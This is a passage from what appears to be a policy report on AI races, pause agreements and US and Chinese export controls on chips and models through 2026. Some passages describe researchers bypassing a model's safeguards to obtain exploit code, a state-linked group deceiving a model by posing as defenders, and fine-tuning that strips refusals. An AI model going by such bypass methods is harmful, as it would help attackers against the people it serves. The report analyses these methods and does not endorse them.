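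Gan's result is most sensitive to how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The game's risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent are much milder than those in the accompanying simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time and a 36-month joint pause does so 2.3 per cent of the time. If governments believed the simulation, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The follower would know this, so it would not be deterred from cheating, however thorough the inspections. Safety research gradually makes a race easier to survive, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

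When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 per cent, governments gained so little from pausing that, with inspections at their normal cost, the agreement ended almost immediately. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Abraham and colleagues, more danger always makes a pause easier to sustain. In Gan's model, the danger must be high enough that governments want a pause but low enough that they would still race to punish a cheater.

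The incentive to cheat also depends on what counts as success. Gan assumes that a follower wins by overtaking the frozen leader, even temporarily. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first. If governments care only about who gets there first, the follower gains nothing by cheating. In the model, both countries pause when AI first automates machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A would pause at a much more advanced stage and for five years. The model's dates therefore don't forecast how long Plan A would last, but the shrinking time to respond would matter for any pause during which compute keeps growing.

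### Restraint by one country

In the simulation, each country's safety also depends heavily on the other's. A 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can then end the danger from its rival, for example by stepping in to stop it. If the follower instead completes its own, less careful programme, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent. If only the leader pauses, for as long as it can keep its lead, and the follower still completes its programme, the chance is 94 per cent when the follower learns nothing from the leader and 47 per cent when it adopts half of the leader's safety advances.

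Domestic rules can backfire in a way that resembles leakage. Gan tested a cap on the leader's monthly risk. It lowered the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent, but with the follower racing, the worldwide chance of catastrophe rose from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slowed the leader most at the highest levels of capability, where the follower could catch up and add its own dangers. Fixed limits on the share of compute used for capability research worked better because they spread the delay over the whole period. With 5 per cent of compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety, the worldwide chance of catastrophe fell to 41 per cent.

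The leader can also try to gain time by slowing the follower down, which doesn't require the follower's consent. In the simulation, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the speed at which techniques reach the follower lengthens it to 14.9 months. Gan did not model what such restrictions would cost or whether governments could enforce them.

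## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting the sale of AI chips and the machines that make them. China now has far less computing power than the United States. Its developers have still trained competitive models, partly because they could rent chips in Southeast Asia that they could not buy at home.

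### The first rules and the gaps they left

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. BIS said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The rules defined restricted chips by their performance, so a company could design chips that stayed just under the limits. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made the H800 for China, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips.

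BIS closed that gap in October 2023. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the new rules also covered countries in the Middle East and the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chipmaking machines. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that BIS also claimed authority over more goods that foreign companies make outside the United States.

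These rules left most of the world free to buy AI chips, and a chip in Malaysia could be shipped on to China or rented to a Chinese company. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to address this with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The chip industry's trade association called the rule "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered mainstream products regardless of their use or how few a customer bought (SIA, 2025).

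Days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration took 18 months to replace it. Reuters reports that the delay let data centres multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

In December 2025 President Trump also relaxed the controls on China itself, allowing sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that Commerce would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, provides among other conditions that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and that the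 buyer must screen its customers to prevent remote access by forbidden parties.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Reports give different dates in November 2026 for the rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule. Commerce's release (BIS 2026) is dated 15 November, the department filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on the 19th. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and it should stop companies from getting round the chip controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

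Its main provision requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Total processing performance is the speed of a chip's calculations multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 of them, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 2,048 H800s to train the V3 model it released in December 2024, so a training run of that size is well above the threshold.

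Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule deals with some obvious evasions. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot evade the rule by splitting a cluster across sites. An installed chip needs a new licence if the operator starts renting it to Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

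American officials cannot watch every foreign data centre, so the rule relies on exporters. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter has to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide it, the law treats the exporter as knowing that the chips are for a forbidden use. This gives an operator a reason to reveal its customers if it wants more Nvidia chips, but does little about one that already has enough.

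Recommendation systems, such as those that rank goods in an online shop, are exempt if the operator files a report. They run on the same chips as general-purpose models, so somebody has to check that the operator reported honestly.

The rule's second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, except those to buyers Washington has approved in advance.

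These countries have little reason of their own to enforce American controls, because they earn money from data centres and any security benefit goes mainly to the United States. The US Commerce Department therefore warned that it would look out for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions, further licence rules or blacklisting (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

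The Commerce Department now also maintains that an earlier rule always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, including those in a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it has asked violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". Many companies had understood that renting chips was legal as long as the chips stayed out of China.

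### Diversion

Estimates of chip smuggling come from trade records and investigations of particular companies. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference in this product is hard to explain that way. An earlier Epoch estimate, from April 2026, used other methods and had a low end of 290,000 chips or the equivalent in compute.

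*美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) summarizes in Korean a *Financial Times* investigation of one supply chain. The United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but not its American affiliate Aivres, which kept buying Nvidia chips. In the year from December 2024, Aivres sent $4.6 billion of goods to the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. People familiar with the trade told the newspaper that much of the hardware had gone on to China. In late 2024, American inspectors had found advanced chips still in their boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian site.

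Nvidia required large customers to show three years of company records and to prove that most of their owners and managers were not Chinese citizens. Buyers could meet these conditions by working through foreign companies. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. The $4.6 billion may include some of the same servers as the gap in the trade records, so adding the two sums could count those servers twice.

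Court cases involve similar sums. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes an allegation that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening, and blamed a complicated supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud companies.

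Once the chips are in China, controlling who uses them is even harder. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* describes a Reuters review of 26 Chinese procurement and company records from 2026. Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the US blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s from a local supplier and signed five contracts to rent H200s and other Nvidia chips. The two purchased chips make no military difference. The rental contracts matter more, because a licence condition on one Chinese buyer does little if other Chinese companies can rent out the same kind of chip.

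### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could train models on Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them, by renting access to them in other countries. One investor told AFP that the chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Alibaba and ByteDance mostly trained their most advanced models this way. Chinese companies could also rent compute inside the United States, but Carnegie supposes they preferred other countries, where American agencies have less power to monitor them.

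Carnegie also notes that BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports earlier, and suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an urgent threat. Congress became concerned sooner, and Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

The Institute for Progress expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total AI compute, including rented chips, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A quarter of that would be about 700,000 H100s, with a range of 450,000 to 1.2 million. Both figures are rough. *How much US compute is China renting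 from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and apparently do not tell the US government either.

This is a form of leakage, but Washington has more power over it than Kyoto's members had over foreign steel mills, because the foreign data centres run on American chips and need new ones every few years. Rented compute is also easier to cut off than smuggled chips, which BIS cannot remove once they are in China. After the February deadline, it should be clearer how much rented compute the November rule will cut off.

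### Licensed sales and Beijing's reluctance

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of licence records that Commerce had kept private (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies, and Commerce approved 879,000. About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

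An H200 is about as powerful as an H100 by the November rule's measure, so the approved chips would have added around 30 per cent to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. But Reuters reported that none had been delivered by May, and a Commerce official told the committee in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

American conditions are one reason. Another is that Beijing was reportedly reluctant to let companies buy the H200 while China's own chip industry was gaining momentum, according to AFP reporting in Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* had already reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

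Requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more American hardware than their government wanted them to buy, and free-riding may explain part of the difference. Each company would benefit from a strong Chinese chip industry, but would rather train its models on Nvidia's chips and leave others to support that industry by buying Chinese chips, which are less convenient. Beijing makes all of them contribute by discouraging purchases of foreign chips.

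### Chinese-made chips

Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute for American ones. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main producer, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with American production of about 6.89 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output, measured in compute, is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

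These figures leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers. In September 2026, Huawei announced that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Developers can make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, though this takes more electricity and engineering time. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* expects China to accept these drawbacks in return for a supply that no foreign government can cut off.

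The controls also restrict what Huawei can make. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory. Whether China stays short of memory and advanced chip factories depends on governments outside the United States.

### Chipmaking machines: free-riding among exporters

The most advanced chips need lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. To keep them out of China, Washington needed to persuade only one government. For most other chipmaking machines it also needed Japan's cooperation, because Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron compete with American ones.

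Suppose two exporting countries share a Chinese market worth 10 to them in total. Each country gains security worth 6 if China doesn't get the machines, but that happens only if both refuse to sell.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 10 |
| A sells | A 10, B 0 | A 5, B 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to sell is stronger than the temptation to defect in climate policy, because a country that refuses alone loses its sales and gains no security. If denying China the machines were worth more than 10 to both countries, they would be in an assurance game. American officials probably value that denial more than Dutch or Japanese officials do, so the problem is also partly one of different goals.

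In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales to China first, while their foreign rivals could keep selling. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join in early 2023, but Japan's rules took effect only that July and the Dutch rules in September, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime. Deliveries continued into 2024, and China accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter.

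In the example, a penalty worth more than 4 would keep the second country from selling as long as the first refused. Washington can impose one because most foreign machines contain American parts or depend on American technology, and it claims the right to control them on that basis. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended that claim to more foreign-made machines but exempted countries with comparable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Montreal Protocol similarly exempted non-members that kept to its limits.

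Unlike the Montreal Protocol's penalty, this one gives foreign manufacturers a reason to design American parts out of their machines each time the US uses it, and once they have done so the threat no longer works. A ban on sales also leaves China with the machines it bought earlier, and gaps in the rules on servicing have helped Chinese factories keep restricted machines running.

### How far behind China is

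| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Share of the world's AI compute | About 70% | About 15% |
| IFP, for 2026 | New chips, in B300 equivalents | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 (Huawei) |
| ChinaTalk | Total compute, in H100 equivalents | – | 2.8 million, including rented chips |

The first row comes from Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*, which also reports RAND's view that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. The gap in yearly production is much wider than the gap in total compute because production figures leave out the chips that China imported or smuggled and those it rents.

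Chinese models are closer to American ones than these numbers suggest. At the growth rate Gan assumes for compute, a fivefold shortfall amounts to about 14 months of growth, but Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Business Standard describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap between open-weight models and the best private ones. Trump puts the American lead at a year or more, though he has an interest in making it sound large.

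Three things could explain why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap. Chinese developers used rented or smuggled foreign chips. They also learned from American work, through published research and, American officials allege, through distillation. And they got more out of each chip. Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek and Moonshot had redesigned the part of a model that relates each word to the others, so that it needs much less computation and memory. If Gan is right that most of a follower's progress comes from copying, chip controls slow only the smaller part of that progress.

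Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on these chips and had never been money. Creative Strategies reports that Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscribers while it added more. The *Financial Times* investigation found smuggled chips selling in China for several times the normal price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get what they needed legally.

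Statistical research on export controls provides more evidence about their effects on exporters. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls with other American suppliers, before and after. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that were not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced them at home or in friendly countries. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. The study covers controls on named companies rather than the countrywide chip rules, and it does not measure effects on innovation in China. But its results show what companies can lose when their government joins such controls, and why allies might prefer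 to leave them to others.

### Did the controls buy time or hasten self-reliance?

Supporters think the controls protect an American lead that depends on scale. Feith argues that more compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so a shortage holds China back in all three. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule for protecting America's lead.

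Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that restrictions help Chinese competitors by giving them a market Nvidia would otherwise have. Nvidia stood to gain from more sales, but that does not make the argument wrong. A Chinese company that cannot rely on American chips has a strong reason to adapt its software to Huawei's, and Huawei improves its chips faster when it has demanding customers. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

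The evidence on how the controls affected China's drive to make its own chips is indirect, because nobody can observe a China that faced no controls. That drive began well before 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, its plan for industrial self-reliance, the next year. The controls did not start the effort, though they may have made companies take it more seriously. Chinese patent counts would not settle the question, because China's subsidies grew during the same years as the controls, and a study would have to separate the effects of the two.

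The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test of whether reopening sales would weaken China's commitment to its own chips. Washington partly lifted the ban, but Beijing was reluctant to see companies buy, so allowing sales did not obviously weaken that commitment. The test is imperfect because it followed three years of controls, which may be why Beijing no longer trusts American supply. It does suggest that reopening sales would not simply reverse the effects of the controls.

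Supporters and critics of the controls may both be right, over different periods. Black-market prices and Huawei's low output are good evidence that the controls make compute scarce in China now. The claim that they will leave China stronger in ten years is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Huawei also still has to overcome its shortage of memory and chipmaking machines.

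The controls also affect whether the United States and China could agree to a pause. Roussel and colleagues found that a country that is far behind is harder to persuade. A country that is losing ground because of its rival's export rules has an additional reason to refuse. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for restraint. But Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 suggests that the Chinese government would value this offer less than demand from Chinese companies implies, unless the offer included the newer chips that Washington least wants to sell.

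## Export controls on models: the US order of June 2026 and China's draft list

Chip controls limit who can train a model, but a country without the chips can still use models others have trained. In 2026 the United States and China both moved to restrict the models themselves. The American order cut off two online services for 19 days. China's draft covers the files and know-how behind online services, but not the services themselves.

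### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such uses. It limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

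Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

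The letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write exploit code. Anthropic found that all the other models it tested, including weaker ones of its own, could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its product, but Fortune (2026) also quoted a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research and said it was not geared to offensive purposes. Officials may have known more than they said. The head of BIS told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

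Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

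Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing them, and prompt warnings when someone finds a serious way around the safeguards. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers' cooperation with the government before a release was voluntary, but the export order gave officials a way to press for it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

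### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to make or use a controlled item. Showing this technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question is also an export. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

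In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreign customers use software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks that power. Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model through distillation, so selling access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court. The rules on foreigners in the United States exclude compiled programs, although an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a compiled program.

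Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the court may never decide whether it was lawful, and a future order could face the same challenge. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical criteria, so that developers would know in advance which models it covered.

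### How foreign developers and governments responded

The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Sakana of Japan promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, present all three as responses to Washington. The advertising probably was, but training a model takes time, so the order gave these developers a selling point for work they had already done.

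Allied governments had received no warning and, at first, no exemption. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with GPS, whose civilian signal the United States stopped degrading in 2000 but could still deny in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

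Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and they see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to building frontier models alone. They suggest that other countries run open-weight models on computers they control, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so an American order meant partly to keep a capability from China could push America's allies towards Chinese models. So far the evidence for such a shift is limited to statements and product launches, which are weaker evidence than figures on how many customers switched.

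### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

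China's draft list would ban the export of AI tools that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of several tests.

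| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | None by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Size | Two trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| Ranking | Among the world's top ten | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The first threshold matches the one in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of private American models. No Chinese model comes within a factor of five of it. The size test matters more because Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of the network for each request, which can have many parameters without needing much compute. A developer could avoid the test by staying just below two trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the American chip limits. The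 ranking test would be harder to avoid, but it is vague. ChinaTalk thinks a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough to meet it, and the measures include how many requests a model receives worldwide.

"Core technology" includes weights, source code, architecture and methods for training a model or running it faster. A separate rule would require a licence for models trained on what China calls "important data", even if none of that data left the country. Developers could avoid the licence requirement if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and they met several other conditions.

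Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which the commerce ministry says the controls would not cover, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). Technology that is already public would also be exempt, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), so the weights of published models would stay available. New open-weight releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry says it would issue as soon as a developer filed. If it does, the list would stop few releases, but developers would have to tell the ministry about each one, and it would have a chance to refuse.

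One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register any new export of the 40 technologies in advance, as well as exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in other cases the ministry may name. The rule on foreign control would apply to deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed that deal in December 2025, and the Chinese government later had it reversed through an investment review.

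Public comment closed on 15 November, but the ministries had published no final list by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, still described the scope as undecided. The licence requirements and bans on the new items were therefore not yet in force. Companies still had a duty to register, though Akin considered it unsettled which activities this covered.

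China presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). Analysts cited by Global Times say the aim is to protect national security and stop core technologies from leaving the country. In 2023 China objected to countries using AI controls to hold others back, but now that it has technology worth withholding, it is preparing its own controls.

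Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the ability of new models to carry out cyberattacks. The draft list may be one reason. Concern about misuse may be another, since the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. There may also be a commercial reason, because a company that keeps its weights private can charge for every use.

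Whatever their motives, these companies protect other countries as well as China when they withhold such abilities, but they risk losing users to developers elsewhere that keep publishing. The two governments face much the same problem as the countries that export chipmaking machines. If one country withholds a dangerous model while its rival offers a similar one, it loses business and gains little security. The Chinese draft would reduce this leakage if it slowed open-weight releases, but neither government has made its controls conditional on the other's.

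### Why a model is harder to control than a chip

Unlike AI chips, model weights can be copied and never need replacing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government can order a company to take the weights off its website, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

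*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals within minutes. Anyone who publishes weights therefore has to assume that someone will use the model without its safeguards.

How much this matters depends on what the published models can do. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, on cyberattacks, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. One test was to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the best private models did so on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven out of ten for the strongest private models. The testers had switched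 off the private models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Withholding the best private models still denies attackers some capability, but open-weight models can already carry out some attacks from start to finish.

A company that keeps its weights private can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did, but it has more trouble telling customers apart. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used ordinary accounts to run a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and deceived the model by claiming to be testing defences. A ban by nationality leads such groups to hide who they are and cuts off honest customers.

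#### Distillation

To distil a model, a rival sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Cutting off the rival's access prevents it from collecting more answers but not from training on those it already has. China's draft also leaves room for distillation, since it would require a licence to send weights abroad but not to answer questions from abroad.

According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. The essay cites no independent check of this claim. Outsiders would find it hard to verify, because Anthropic holds the account records and the developers hold their training data. Records of suspicious queries would show only that someone had collected answers, not how much those answers improved a rival's model. A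 resemblance between models wouldn't prove extraction either, because it can also arise when both learn from web pages that contain AI-written text.

If most of China's progress comes from copying, as the follower's does in Gan's model of a pause, restricting access to American models could slow China more than restricting chips. If distillation adds only a little, a ban on foreign users would lose American companies customers and hardly slow China. Neither Gan's model nor the developers' accusations are enough to tell which is true.

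#### Researchers

People who know how to train a model take that knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the research group MacroPolo's count that more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They also say up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of those companies' engineers. That probably overstates the effect, because the export rules don't count citizens or lawful residents as foreign, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Even so, the order barred some of Anthropic's staff from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June. A country that shuts out foreign researchers may also lead them to work for its rivals.

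### Why controls weaken when policy stays the same

An unpublished model that nobody steals can still stop being rare, because others can build an equally good one for less money each year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) uses this decline in cost to explain how controls on dangerous abilities fail. As the cost of acquiring an ability falls, more governments, criminal groups and other actors find it worth paying. The authorities will tolerate only some of them having the ability, so they have to stop a growing number of others. The controls fail if this takes more effort than the authorities can sustain, even if they never relax a rule.

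These invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to reproduce, the cost halves every eight months, and each halving doubles the number of actors willing to pay. Suppose also that an export control quadruples the cost.

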